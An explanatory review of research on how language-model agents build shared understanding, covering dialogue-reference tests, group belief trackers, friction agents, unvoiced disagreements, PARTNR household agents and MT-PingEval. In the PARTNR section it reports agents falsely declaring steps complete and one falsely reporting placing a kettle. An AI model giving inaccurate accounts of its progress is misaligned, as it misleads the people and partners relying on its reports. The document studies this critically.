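Once two speakers have settled which meadow they mean, they may refer to it again much later, perhaps in different words. In *Frame of Reference* (January 2026), Mohapatra and colleagues tested how well models can do this by writing 400 questions about two collections of human dialogues. In Meetup, two people describe the rooms they are in and try to find each other. In Spot the Difference, they compare two slightly different pictures.

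Each question identifies something indirectly, by when it came up, where it was, what it was like, or what a speaker implied. For example, one player asks whether the partner's child's room has a teddy bear, and the partner says no. The partner should later be able to say that the first player's room had one, although nobody said so.

Mohapatra and colleagues compared the full transcript with three ways of storing less than that:

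- **A summary**, which the model updates as the dialogue proceeds.
- **Excerpts** of seven utterances each, from which a search program retrieves the three that best match the question. They tried one search method based on words and another based on numerical representations of meaning.
- **An ontology**, which is the structured record, together with a log of the order of events. The model breaks each question into steps and looks up the entries it needs.

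The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the right keyword, averaged over the four kinds of question.

| What the model received | Llama 3.1 8B, Meetup | Llama 3.1 8B, Spot the Difference | Gemma2 9B, Meetup | Gemma2 9B, Spot the Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 37.5 | 33.0 | 40.5 | 26.5 |
| Summary | 31.0 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 12.5 |
| Excerpts, search by words | 22.5 | 6.5 | 26.5 | 3.0 |
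| Excerpts, search by meaning | 17.5 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 1.0 |
| Ontology | 35.0 | 17.5 | 38.0 | 31.5 |

The full transcript did best in three of the four columns. In the fourth, Gemma on Spot the Difference, the ontology did better, but each score is based on about 200 questions, so a gap of five points could be chance. Mohapatra and colleagues rank the ontology first among the shorter forms, which holds except for Llama on Spot the Difference, where the summary did better. Excerpts did worst overall, probably because the answer often depends on linking remarks from different parts of the conversation.

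Teaching the model to read the transcript helped more than any method of storing it. Worked examples and instructions to keep the speakers' observations separate raised Llama's scores on the full transcript to 55.5 for Meetup and 46.0 for Spot the Difference. Training Llama on about 600 questions from artificial dialogues, with a reward for each correct answer, raised them to 58.0 and 48.5.

The same training raised Llama's ontology score from 35.0 to 45.0 on Meetup, but only from 17.5 to 21.5 on Spot the Difference. The two pictures were so alike that the model often merged them into one, and the record no longer showed which speaker had seen what.

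## The Weights Task and the block puzzle: what a whole group accepts

When two people talk, a "yeah" from the listener is enough to signal agreement, but in a group of three the third person may still disagree. Khebour and colleagues built their common ground tracker for such groups. In the Weights Task, three people share a balance scale and five coloured blocks. They know that the red block weighs 10 grams and have to find the weights of the other four. Everyone sees the same blocks and scale, so the participants differ only in what they have noticed, worked out or accepted.

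### From a remark to a fact

The tracker handles each utterance in three steps:

1. A neural network labels it as a statement, an acceptance or a doubt. Its input covers the words, tone of voice, gestures, actions with the blocks and labels for how the group is collaborating, for this utterance and the three before it.
2. A second component identifies the proposition, such as "red = blue".
3. A set of rules updates the lists of open questions, evidence and accepted facts.

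At the start, each unknown block could weigh 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 grams. A statement adds evidence for or against some of these weights. Accepting a proposition removes every weight that contradicts it. When only one weight is left, it becomes a fact. The table shows this process for the blue block over three turns of a recorded conversation.

| Turn | Label | Blue block afterwards |
|---|---|---|
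| Participant 3 puts red and blue on the scale: "looks like they're fairly equal" | Statement (red = blue) | Evidence against 20, 30, 40 and 50; 10 still an open question |
| Participant 1: "yeah, I suppose" | Acceptance | Fact: 10 grams |
| Participant 3 says that red and blue are both 10 | Statement (red = 10 and blue = 10) | Fact: 10 grams |

Participant 1 then expresses doubt by saying "wait, let's see". The rules cover only statements and acceptances, so the doubt doesn't remove the fact. Khebour and colleagues' commentary on this example is inconsistent with their rules. They treat "red = 10 and blue = 10" as only evidence because nobody has accepted it yet, but under the rules, blue's weight already followed from the "yeah, I suppose" one turn earlier. People don't draw every consequence of what they accept, so the rules can attribute conclusions to a group that its members have not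 reached.

Participant 2 has said nothing so far, but one person's acceptance is enough to create a fact for the whole group. Khebour and colleagues, however, define common ground as what *all* participants accept. They suggest keeping separate lists for each speaker as a future improvement.

### What tone, gesture and action added

Khebour and colleagues tested the tracker on each of ten groups after training it on the other nine. The table gives the average overlap with the correct lists, measured by the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, where 1 is a perfect match.

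| List | All inputs | Words only |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Evidence | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Facts | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Facts and evidence together | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The extra inputs helped only with facts, and the entire gain came from three of the ten groups. In one of these groups, people combined fragments like "ten and ten" with gestures and actions, and the score for facts rose from 0 to 0.79.

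The tracker contributed little to the high scores in the last row. In these tests, the second component looked up each proposition in the human annotations, so the network only had to classify whether somebody had stated or accepted it. Tone of voice alone scored 0.91 on the same measure, higher than any other single input, although tone can hardly reveal which block someone means. In eight of the ten groups, tone, gestures, actions and collaboration labels each gave exactly the same score, which would happen if the networks had labelled nearly everything a statement. Statements make up 72% of the labelled moves, and a program that always output "statement" would get a weighted F1 of about 0.60, compared with 0.61 for the full network.

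Its mistakes are understandable. It mistook the acceptance "So okay" for a statement, and the statement "yeah they're together" for an acceptance. Human annotators also found the distinction difficult, and their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance.

When the tracker had to find the propositions from the text alone, it also got the content wrong. One speaker guessed that green was 20 and that red and blue were 10 each, but the tracker recorded red as 50, green as 20 and purple as 10. *TRACE* (VanderHoeven, Bhalla and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that follows speech, gestures, actions and gaze in real time, as an agent would need to do to take part.

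### Four people and three views

*Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (Zhu, Bradford and colleagues, 2026) removes the participants' shared view. Three "directors" each see a picture of a different side of the same Lego structure, which is three units wide, deep and high, but don't know which side they have. A fourth person, the builder, has no picture but is the only one allowed to touch the blocks. The group finishes when all three directors agree that the builder's structure matches their pictures.

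Annotators marked whether each person accepted, doubted or denied each relation between blocks, such as "green is on red". They worked on the principle that people believe what they see, what they act on and what they say. A program then applied these rules:

- When at least two people accept a relation, it becomes common ground for those people.
- A doubt temporarily removes the doubter from that set of people.
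- A denial deletes the shared belief altogether, as if someone had taken the block away.

Suppose Ana, a director, says that a green block sits on the red one, and the builder puts it there. That relation is now common ground between the two of them. When Ben, another director, nods, it becomes common ground for him too. If he then says "hang on", it remains common ground only for Ana and the builder. If he says "no, that's wrong", it stops being common ground for everyone, even if Ana still believes it.

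These rules record *who* has accepted something, and they can undo an agreement, which neither the Weights Task tracker nor the Traveling Adventurers agent can do. But two people are enough to create an entry, so much of what the program lists is common ground for only part of the group.

Zhu and colleagues compared the rules with language models on data from nine groups that completed the puzzle. They used the structure on the table as the reference, since the group has presumably accepted any block that stays there. The models had to list how the blocks were arranged, either from the builder's actions alone or from annotations of speech, gestures and actions.

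| Method | Input | Overlap per turn | Overlap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Actions | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 4B | Actions | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5-mini | Actions | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | All annotations | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 4B | All annotations | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | All annotations | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Rules | All annotations | 0.06 | 0.37 |

The two sets of model scores are not directly comparable, because the models answered in different formats. GPT-5-mini went from best in one set to worst in the other, where it got nothing right for two of the groups, a result Zhu and colleagues call surprising. I would not read the low score as a lack of understanding, because GPT-5-mini sometimes left out part of the required output, and the researchers then used GPT-5 instead.

 

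The rules did better than GPT-5-mini but worse than both smaller models, even though the rules started from hand-labelled beliefs.

### A perfect score for a group that failed

Zhu and colleagues also asked the models to list each group's common ground and compared their answers with the output of the rules. For the nine successful groups, the overlap at the end was 0.36 for GPT-5-mini, 0.22 for Llama and 0.14 for Qwen. A tenth group built the wrong structure after working for 54 minutes, compared with an average of seven for the others. For that group, GPT-5-mini and Qwen both scored a perfect 1.00.

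The members of this group were so confused about the task and about each other's information that the rules found very little common ground. The models also listed little or nothing. By the usual convention, two empty lists count as a perfect match, so a program that never listed anything would also score 1 whenever the correct list was empty.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models can detect when a group lacks common ground. That is possible, since the same models listed shared beliefs for other groups, but the evidence is a single conversation. An empty list also can't be the whole explanation, because the common ground that the rules found for this group overlapped with its final structure by 0.23, and an empty list would have scored 0.

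### Agents that interrupt

In *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025) train a "friction" agent, a language model that joins a conversation and prompts the group to re-examine an assumption without giving the answer. The agent should intervene in a *frictive state*, when one participant believes something relevant to the task and another sees evidence against it.

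One of their tasks is a well-known logic puzzle. A group sees four cards, for example A, D, 4 and 7, and has to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so the group should turn over A and 7. Many people choose the 4, which cannot break the rule. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, a later study, includes a sample dialogue about this mistake in its 2026 conference version. The agent asks, "Does checking the 4 really reveal something crucial about vowels?" and a simulated participant works out that it does not.

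People rarely interrupt each other like this. In 500 recorded group conversations about the puzzle, annotators found fewer than four such questions per group. Nath and colleagues therefore generated their training data:

1. GPT-4o read part of a conversation and described the conflicting beliefs.
2. It wrote several possible interruptions and scored each from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers paired better interruptions with worse ones. With some variation of the cards, this gave 68,618 pairs for the card puzzle, and simulated conversations gave another 56,698 for the Weights Task.
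4. Llama 3 8B learned from the pairs to prefer the better interruption.

The last step minimises

(1 − β(Δ*R* + Δ*R*′))²

where

Δ*R* = log [π(*f*_w | φ, *x*) / π₀(*f*_w | φ, *x*)] − log [π(*f*_l | φ, *x*) / π₀(*f*_l | φ, *x*)]

Here *x* is the conversation, φ is the description of the conflicting beliefs, and *f*_w and *f*_l are the better and worse interruptions. π is the probability under the model in training, and π₀ is the probability under a fixed earlier version. Δ*R* measures how far training has shifted the model towards the better interruption. Δ*R*′ is the same quantity without φ, which matters because the finished agent receives only the conversation and has to recognise the conflict on its own. If β is 10, for example, the loss reaches zero when the two terms add up to 0.1, which means a shift of about 5% in the odds with φ and 5% without it.

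GPT-4o then compared each agent's interruptions with those of a model trained only to copy good ones. On the card puzzle, it preferred the friction agent's interruptions 75.7% of the time. The best of the other agents, trained on the same pairs with the standard method of direct preference optimisation (DPO), was preferred 70.8% of the time. On transcripts of real Weights Task groups, the figures were 90.9% and 89.0%. But GPT-4o had also written the training data, and judging a single interruption doesn't show what the group would do next.

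### Groups that ignore the advice

Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, let the conversations continue. Copies of GPT-4o-mini played the group members, and an agent interrupted on each of ten turns. In half of the tests, the members were told to acknowledge the agent's advice aloud but not act on it. The table shows how often groups chose exactly the right cards, and the number of propositions Weights Task groups had accepted by the end, reduced according to their error rate.

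| How the agent was trained | Right cards | Right cards, advice ignored | Propositions | Propositions, advice ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying good interruptions | 35.5% | 28.3% | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Copying whole conversations | 36.9% | 47.4% | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 40.9% | 38.2% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Preference pairs (IPO) | 35.2% | 39.1% | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 41.8% | 42.8% | 4.9 | 5.3 |
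| Friction | 48.5% | 52.6% | 4.6 | 7.8 |

Groups with the friction agent chose the right cards most often in both conditions. On the Weights Task, they came third under normal conditions but made fewer mistakes than the leaders. The DPO agent helped its groups agree on more, but 17% of what they accepted per turn was wrong, compared with about 7% for groups with the friction agent. The size of a group's common ground is therefore a poor measure of success by itself.

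The friction agent's groups did better when they were told to ignore it. Nath and colleagues suggest that members who resisted the advice kept restating and refining their claims, and so agreed on more of them. If so, the benefit came more from the extra discussion than from following the advice. The members may also have ignored the agent less thoroughly than instructed. Every group in the experiment had an agent that interrupted, so the results can't show whether interrupting is better than staying quiet. The groups also included no people, and the researchers name human trials as the next step.

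They also offer a theoretical reason for the friction agent's lead. Standard training assumes that an agent's action takes effect as chosen, but a group may change it:

*P*(*a* | *s*) = Σ π_I(*a*′ | *s*) × π_C(*a* | *s*, *a*′), summed over *a*′

In situation *s*, the agent makes suggestion *a*′ with probability π_I, and the group turns it into action *a* with probability π_C. If the agent always suggests the right answer, A and 7, but the group adds the 4 three times out of ten, the group is right only 70% of the time. Nath and colleagues prove that DPO and a similar method, IPO, do not account for such changes. But the friction agent's loss has no term for them either, and the agent learned from the same kind of pairs, so the proof does not explain why it did better.

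### Training the listener

The group members can also learn to handle advice better. Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, compute the probability of each of a member's replies twice, once in the normal situation and once after a note saying that the suggestion will definitely not help. Training rewards progress on the task and penalises any difference between the two probabilities, so that the member chooses the 7 because the rule requires it and not because someone recommended it. A very strong penalty would teach the member to disregard good advice too, and a moderate one worked best.

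On the Weights Task, these members scored 14.06 on a measure that multiplies the size of the common ground by its accuracy. The next best method, DPO, scored 9.56. On the card puzzle, they scored 0.88 against 0.82. Training never rewarded them for agreeing. In preliminary tests, Nath and Krishnaswamy found that rewarding consensus often made the answers less correct.

### Disagreement that nobody notices

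A friction agent looks for conflicting beliefs in a conversation, but some conflicts don't show up there. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer to learn "Torch" before debugging it. The engineer agrees and spends a week on PyTorch, but the lead meant an older system written in another programming language. The two agents who agreed on "2 PM" in different time zones had the same problem.

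Liu and colleagues have a model write multiple-choice questions about what the participants have settled. Each participant answers separately, and different answers reveal a possible disagreement. Asking people directly whether they disagree doesn't help, because they think they agree. The model only has to predict where participants might disagree, not determine whether two people mean the same thing.

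To test this, they generated conversations with planted disagreements and had a language model answer for each participant. The table gives F1 scores for finding the planted disagreements.

| Model | Listing disagreements directly | Writing questions | Writing questions with private context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.2 | 49.5 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8 | 43.0 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.3 | 28.0 | 75.8 |
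| Qwen3 8B, trained for the task | – | 51.8 | – |

"Private context" means each participant's unstated goals and assumptions. The small Qwen model did far better with this context than GPT-5.4 did without it, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the task is difficult because the models lack information. This is plausible, but the planted disagreements were closely tied to those goals and assumptions, so giving them to a model nearly gives it the answers. The trained model's lead over GPT-5.4 is small enough that it could be due to chance.

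It did better in 18 real meetings with 43 participants. It found an average of 2.89 unvoiced disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4. The participants accepted 94.5% of the differences in their answers as genuine.

The questions also helped teams of language models. On HiddenBench, a set of problems for such teams, questions from the trained model raised the success rate from 24.6% to 35.4%. The percentages fit a set of 65 problems, which would mean the teams solved seven more. Questions from the untrained Qwen model led to almost as much extra discussion, but teams solved only two more problems than with no questions. This suggests that the content of the questions matters as well as the extra discussion.

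### Instructions that a builder can use

The friction agents worked on tasks in which everyone sees the same cards or blocks, a limitation that Zhu and colleagues point out in their MapTask study. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) tested language models on the block puzzle, where players don't all see the same thing. They used a text-only simulator from *CRAFT* (2026), in which models play the three directors and the builder for 20 turns. Some games start with part of the structure in place, so the table shows how many percentage points of the structure the players added.

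| Set-up | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One builder who sees all three views | 62.4 | 63.5 |
| Directors and a builder who all see all three views | 10.1 | 16.1 |
| Directors with separate views | 5.8 | 7.9 |

(In the last row, the columns refer to the directors, and the builder is always GPT-4.1-mini.)

Most of the loss occurred once the models had to instruct each other, even when nobody had private information. The comparison somewhat overstates this loss, because the lone builder also received three legal moves per turn, chosen with knowledge of the finished structure.

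VanderHoeven and colleagues analysed the failures using Grice's four maxims, under which speakers should be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as necessary. They predicted that untrue or irrelevant instructions would lead to impossible moves, and that unclear instructions, or ones with too much or too little information, would lead to legal but wrong moves. They measure how much of a director's knowledge an instruction conveys by dividing the number of true facts in it by the number of facts it either contains or should still convey. If Ana's side lacks three blocks and she correctly describes one, her score is 1/3. Even a perfectly clear instruction for one block therefore scores below 1 when other blocks are missing, although the builder can place only one per turn.

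The experiments broadly supported the predicted order of severity. Moves succeeded more often when directors described a block's colour, size and layer correctly. Longer messages from one of the directors hurt the weaker builder's performance but not the stronger one's, and putting two instructions into one message made almost no difference.

Prompting the builder to consider the maxims raised the gain from 5.8 to 8.7 points when the directors were GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 7.9 to 8.4 when they were GPT-5.4-mini. Both results depended on a tool that estimated how far each instruction would advance the structure, which a human builder would not have. Without the tool, the score changed by −0.1 points with the same prompt and GPT-4.1-mini directors, so these groups removed about as much correct work as they added.

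Some directors kept giving instructions after their own side was complete, and builders who followed them made significantly more failed moves. A director could have avoided this without estimating anyone's beliefs. It only needed to compare its own picture with the board, which it could see, to find that it had nothing left to ask for.

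## Household agents in PARTNR: messages that do not align what each knows

The directors in the block puzzle could see the board they were giving instructions about, but an agent in the kitchen doesn't know what its partner has found in the bedroom unless the partner tells it. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 100,000 household tasks for such situations, set in 60 simulated homes. A robot and a simulated human share each home. They know its layout but have to explore to find the objects.

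In the original version the agents could not talk. The table shows how they did with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in control.

| Who plans | Tasks completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 73% | 2,519 |
| Two agents that plan separately | 73% | 3,295 |
| One planner that controls both and sees what each sees | 74% | 2,298 |

The third row indicates what perfect communication could achieve. It would save about 30% of the steps but hardly raise the success rate.

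Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, added a channel for typed messages to PARTNR. In theory, free and complete communication makes a two-agent planning problem, like the one in the Cards game, as easy as planning with a single planner. They tested whether language models come close to this in practice, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, which are all now old.

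They argue that neither agent can solve the tasks alone, because only the humanoid can clean, fill or switch things on. But the humanoid can also do everything the robot can, so it could in principle finish a task alone. Messages are therefore useful here but not essential, whereas in MutualFriends neither player could find the answer without the other.

### Measuring two pictures of one home

Each agent keeps a tree-shaped graph of the home. The house branches into rooms, the rooms into furniture, and the furniture into objects. The program adds a node when the agent observes something new.

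Let *V* be the set of things an agent has observed. Its belief set *B* contains *V* plus everything mentioned in the messages it has received. (In MindCraft, by contrast, the players reported their own beliefs.)

Suppose a home has a kitchen and a bedroom, and both agents know this from the layout. Ana, the robot, has also seen a counter and a kettle in the kitchen. Ben, the humanoid, has seen a bed and a lamp in the bedroom. Ana writes, "The kettle is on the kitchen counter," which mentions three things. The measures work as follows:

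- **Convergence** is the number of things in both sets divided by the number in either. For observations, this is 2/6, or 0.33. Ben's belief set now also contains the kettle and the counter, so for beliefs it is 4/6, or 0.67. The difference, +0.33, is what the message contributed.
- **Information novelty** is the share of mentioned things that the sender has observed and the receiver has not. Here it is 2/3.
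- **Belief-sensitive messaging** compares that share with the share of such things in everything the sender has observed. Two of Ana's four nodes are new to Ben, so the score is 2/3 − 2/4, or +0.17. A positive score means that she favoured things he lacked.

Now suppose that Ana had instead written, "I'll put the mug on the shelf," when neither had seen a mug or a shelf.

| Ana's message | Convergence of beliefs | Change due to the message | Novelty | Belief-sensitive messaging |
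|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The kettle is on the kitchen counter." | 0.67 | +0.33 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| "I'll put the mug on the shelf." | 0.25 | −0.08 | 0 | −0.50 |

The second message lowers convergence because the measure adds the mug to Ben's belief set but not to that of Ana, the sender, although she mentioned it. If both sets included the mug and the shelf, convergence would rise to 4/8, or 0.5, and the two would agree about a mug that may not exist.

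The name "belief-sensitive messaging" also overstates what the metric measures. It uses what Ben has actually seen, not what Ana thinks he has seen, so Ana could score well by describing whatever room she is in, without any second-order belief about Ben.

### Less duplicated work, fewer finished tasks

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür compared silent agents with agents that could send messages, either by spending a turn on each message or by attaching it to any action without using an extra turn. They tested each messaging setup with a prompt to write sparingly and with one that encouraged messages. The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. "Same action" is how often the agents picked the same action on the same target when both were choosing at once.

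| Condition | Tasks completed | Same action | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 70.6% | 94.1% | 0 |
| Messages take a turn | 52.9% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| Messages take a turn, encouraged | 47.1% | 0% | 4.2 |
| Free messages | 41.2% | 22.4% | 13.4 |
| Free messages, encouraged | 39.2% | 1.4% | 19.2 |

Talking almost eliminated duplicated actions, but agents that talked finished fewer tasks than silent agents in every condition. The paper reports comparing them on 80 tasks, but the success rates correspond to whole numbers of tasks only if the total was 51. If the total was 51, the silent agents completed 36 tasks and the talking agents completed between 20 and 27.

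When sending a message took a turn, Haiku's success rate fell by 37 percentage points and Mistral's by 5. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür report both drops as statistically significant, but Mistral's drop amounts to four of the 80 tasks, which could easily be chance.

When messages take a turn, duplicated actions drop partly because an agent that is sending a message isn't repeating its partner's action. This cannot explain the 72-point drop when messages don't take a turn, so the agents did divide the work better.

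Duplicated work may even have helped the silent agents. If both agents look for the kettle, the task can still succeed when one of them fails. But once Ana writes that she will handle it, Ben stops looking, and nobody makes up for any mistake she makes. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür did not test this explanation, but they found games in which one agent announced that a step was complete, the other confirmed it, and both stopped with the task unfinished. Silent agents given the same tasks kept working and finished the remaining steps.

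### How the pictures drifted apart

In the two-room home, silent agents that both search the kitchen and then the bedroom duplicate all their work and end up knowing the same things about the home. If they agree that Ana takes the kitchen and Ben the bedroom, they duplicate nothing, but the convergence of their observations stays at 0.33. Dividing the work well therefore makes their knowledge of the home less alike unless they tell each other what they found.

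The next table shows how far the two agents' pictures had converged by the end of a task. The last column is the convergence of observations plus the gain that Dongre and Hakkani-Tür report for mentions of things that at least one agent had observed.

| Condition | Observations | Beliefs | Beliefs, observed things only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Messages take a turn | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
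| Messages take a turn, encouraged | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Free messages | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Free messages, encouraged | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The study's central finding is that messages about things at least one agent had observed brought the agents' beliefs closer, by 0.06 to 0.19, but mentions of things neither had observed more than cancelled this gain. As a result, the agents' beliefs converged less than their observations did in every condition. About two-thirds of all mentions were of unobserved things. Only 12% told the partner about something the sender had seen and the partner had not, and with free messages only 8% did.

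"Unobserved" mentions include both objects an agent has made up and objects it plans to find. If the task is to move a lamp and Ana proposes to look for it, she has mentioned something neither agent has seen, but she hasn't made it up. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür call unobserved mentions "hallucinated or forecasted" and do not report how many there were of each.

The labels themselves may also be wrong in places. One task was to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to the kitchen shelves. The robot reported that it had put the pineapple on a kitchen counter, and told its partner to put the food next to it. The message named the pineapple, the food, the counter and the kitchen, and the program classed two of the four as unobserved by either agent. So at least one thing that the robot had apparently just used counted as unobserved. (This message worked well, and the pair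 completed the whole task, whereas silent agents had completed a third of it.)

The program also recognises only exact names, such as "counter_68". When GPT-4.1-mini checked 60 messages, it found more than three times as many mentions and classed 82% of them as unobserved. In free messages, the program caught only 15% of the mentions, because the agents usually wrote something like "the lamp". The figures for the free channel therefore describe a small part of what the agents discussed.

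It is also unclear whether differences in the agents' beliefs caused the failures. When messages were free, beliefs converged more (0.61) than when messages took a turn (0.51), but the agents completed fewer tasks. The last column comes from recalculating the scores afterwards. No agents played with the unobserved mentions removed, so it is unknown whether removing them would have raised the success rate.

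A false agreement caused the trouble in one of the worst games. The agents had to move a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, then put all three on a chair in the dining room. On the first step, the robot reported that the kettle was already in the entryway. The humanoid wrote that it couldn't find the kettle, but one step later confirmed that this part of the task was complete. When the robot then admitted that it didn't know where the kettle was, the humanoid corrected it, saying the kettle had already been moved.

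The agents skipped the lamp and the backpack, which they couldn't find, and the humanoid finally reported, falsely, that it was placing the kettle on a chair. They completed none of the task, while silent agents had completed 83% of it. Both agents had accepted that the kettle was in the entryway. This was false, but for a while it was common ground in Stalnaker's sense.

### Do the agents need training?

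In a poster about the study, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür conclude that household agents need "policies trained for grounded reference, partner-belief tracking, and persistent common ground". The experiment makes two simpler remedies look unpromising, at least for these models. Encouraging more messages did not help, and neither did making them free. The second result is not very surprising, since the agents had up to 10,000 steps per task and sent only about four messages when each one took a turn. (MT-PingEval, the next case, also tests whether more talk helps, in text games.)

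However, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür did not train any agents, so the study cannot show that training would work, or that only training would. They compared prompts that changed how much the agents wrote, but not prompts that told the agents to mention only what they had seen or to list what their partner knew before writing.

A program could also check messages before they are sent. The original benchmark by Chang and colleagues already restricts agents to acting on objects they have observed. A similar check could reject a message that names an object missing from the sender's graph. It would miss vague references such as "the lamp" and false reports about real objects, so another check would have to compare claims of progress with the state of the home.

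The agents might not need sentences to align what they know. Szlatincsán and colleagues found that their household agents coordinated better when they received their partner's knowledge of objects directly. They also recommend that a robot confirm any prediction about its partner by observation before it acts.

Prompting alone can also make an agent track its partner's beliefs. *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes CoBel-World, a system that stores entries such as "Alice believes that Bob believes the apple is in the bedroom". A language model updates these entries, predicts what the partner will do, and sends a message only if it expects a conflict or finds that the two agents' beliefs differ. On another set of household tasks, two GPT-4o agents using CoBel-World finished in 52 steps on average, compared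 with about 60 for two earlier systems, and wrote less than a third as much.

Without the part that updates and predicts beliefs, CoBel-World took 68 steps. The gain from this part came without any training, but, as with MindDial, it may not come from modelling the partner, because the part also adds reasoning and decides when to talk.

Training can also help, even when it does not target belief tracking. In *LLawCo*, Zhou, Gan and Cherian (2026) built a separate version of PARTNR with messages. They had a model analyse its own failed games and condense the reasons for failure into five rules, such as double-checking that every object is in place before declaring a task done. They then trained the model on successful games that followed the rules, with a written justification for each action. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

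| Model | Silent | Talking, untrained | Talking, trained on rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 49 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73 | 70 | 75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59 | 60 | 61 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 64 | 70 | 74 |

Even without training, Qwen did better when it could talk, so the losses Dongre and Hakkani-Tür found do not occur with every model and set-up. Training improved all four talking agents, although none of Qwen's rules requires it to estimate what its partner knows. Both the rules and the training mattered. Qwen completed 69% of tasks with the rules only in its prompt and 67% after training without them.

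Zhou and colleagues did not train the silent agents in the same way, so some of the trained agents' lead may come from better habits, such as checking that the work is finished, rather than from what the agents told each other.

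## MT-PingEval: whether language models gain from taking turns

The agents in PARTNR finished fewer household tasks when they could talk, but they also had to search rooms and carry objects, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from the conversation. MT-PingEval, a benchmark by Eisenstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tests only the conversation. In each of its five games, two copies of a model hold different private information and have to reach one answer by exchanging short texts. Only the number of turns changes, while the length limit for the whole conversation stays the same.

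| Game | What the players have | What they must find |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | One board each, from different moments in the same game | Which board came first |
| COVR | One picture each, and the same question | The answer, which depends on both pictures |
| MD3 | One photograph for the describer, six for the guesser | The matching photograph, if there is one |
| Tangram | One geometric shape for the describer, four for the guesser | The matching shape, if there is one |
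| Name-game | A list each of 9, 16 or 25 people, with five facts per person | The one person on both lists |

(The name-game is a variant of MutualFriends.)

### The same words in more turns

Each player may write 128 tokens (words or parts of words) in total, or roughly 100 words. The allowance is split evenly over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. With 2 turns, one player writes a single message and the other answers at once. With 16, each player can write eight messages of about a dozen words. Some models reason privately before they reply ("thinking"), which doesn't count towards the limit.

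In principle, extra turns should never lower a pair's score. Ana can take the message she would have sent in the two-turn game, cut it into eight pieces and send them one by one, whatever Ben says in between. By the end, he knows what he would have known after the long message. A pair can therefore always match its two-turn score, and a good pair should often beat it, because Ben can use his turns to tell Ana what he still needs.

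This argument applies to the best possible players. A real model has to plan a description across eight turns, and because unused tokens don't carry over, a five-token question wastes the other eleven in that turn. But if a model does worse with 16 turns than with 2, the reason is how it manages the conversation, since everything it said in 2 turns would also fit in 16.

### Levels of interactivity

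Extra turns help only in games that require them. Eisenstein and colleagues call a game *level-k interactive* if *k* messages of at most *n* tokens each are enough for the answering player to achieve an expected score above some threshold *c*. At level 0, Ana can answer without hearing from Ben. At level 1 she needs one message from him, and at level 2 she has to send him a message first. A pair that can solve a game at one level can also solve it at the next, so the lowest level that works is the informative one.

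This example extends one from MT-PingEval. Ana has to say whether her picture contains more beads than Ben's. Ben's picture contains beads, buttons and coins, but he doesn't know the question, and each message can hold only two words.

- If Ben speaks first, he has to pick one kind of object to report, such as "three coins". He picks beads one time in three. Otherwise Ana has to guess and is right half the time, so her expected score is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.
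- If Ana first asks "Beads?", Ben answers "three beads" and she is always right.

With a threshold of 0.9, this game is level 2 but not level 1. If a message could hold six words, Ben could report all three counts straight away, and the game would drop to level 1. So the level depends on message length. It also depends on the players, because a strong model can say more in the same space. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore use the levels to guide game design and don't calculate them for the benchmark's five games.

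### Results by game

MT-PingEval tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash with and without thinking, GPT-4o, and two small open models, Qwen-VL 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on 1,000 examples of each game.

On both image-selection games, MD3 and tangram, every model did worse as the number of turns rose, mainly because the models stopped early. On MD3, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 turns on average. If a 16-turn game ends on the fourth turn, the describer has sent only two messages, or 32 tokens at most, whereas the two-turn game would have allowed it 128. Telling the guesser in the prompt that asking was better than guessing wrongly did not solve the problem. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the models' criterion for having understood enough was too low.

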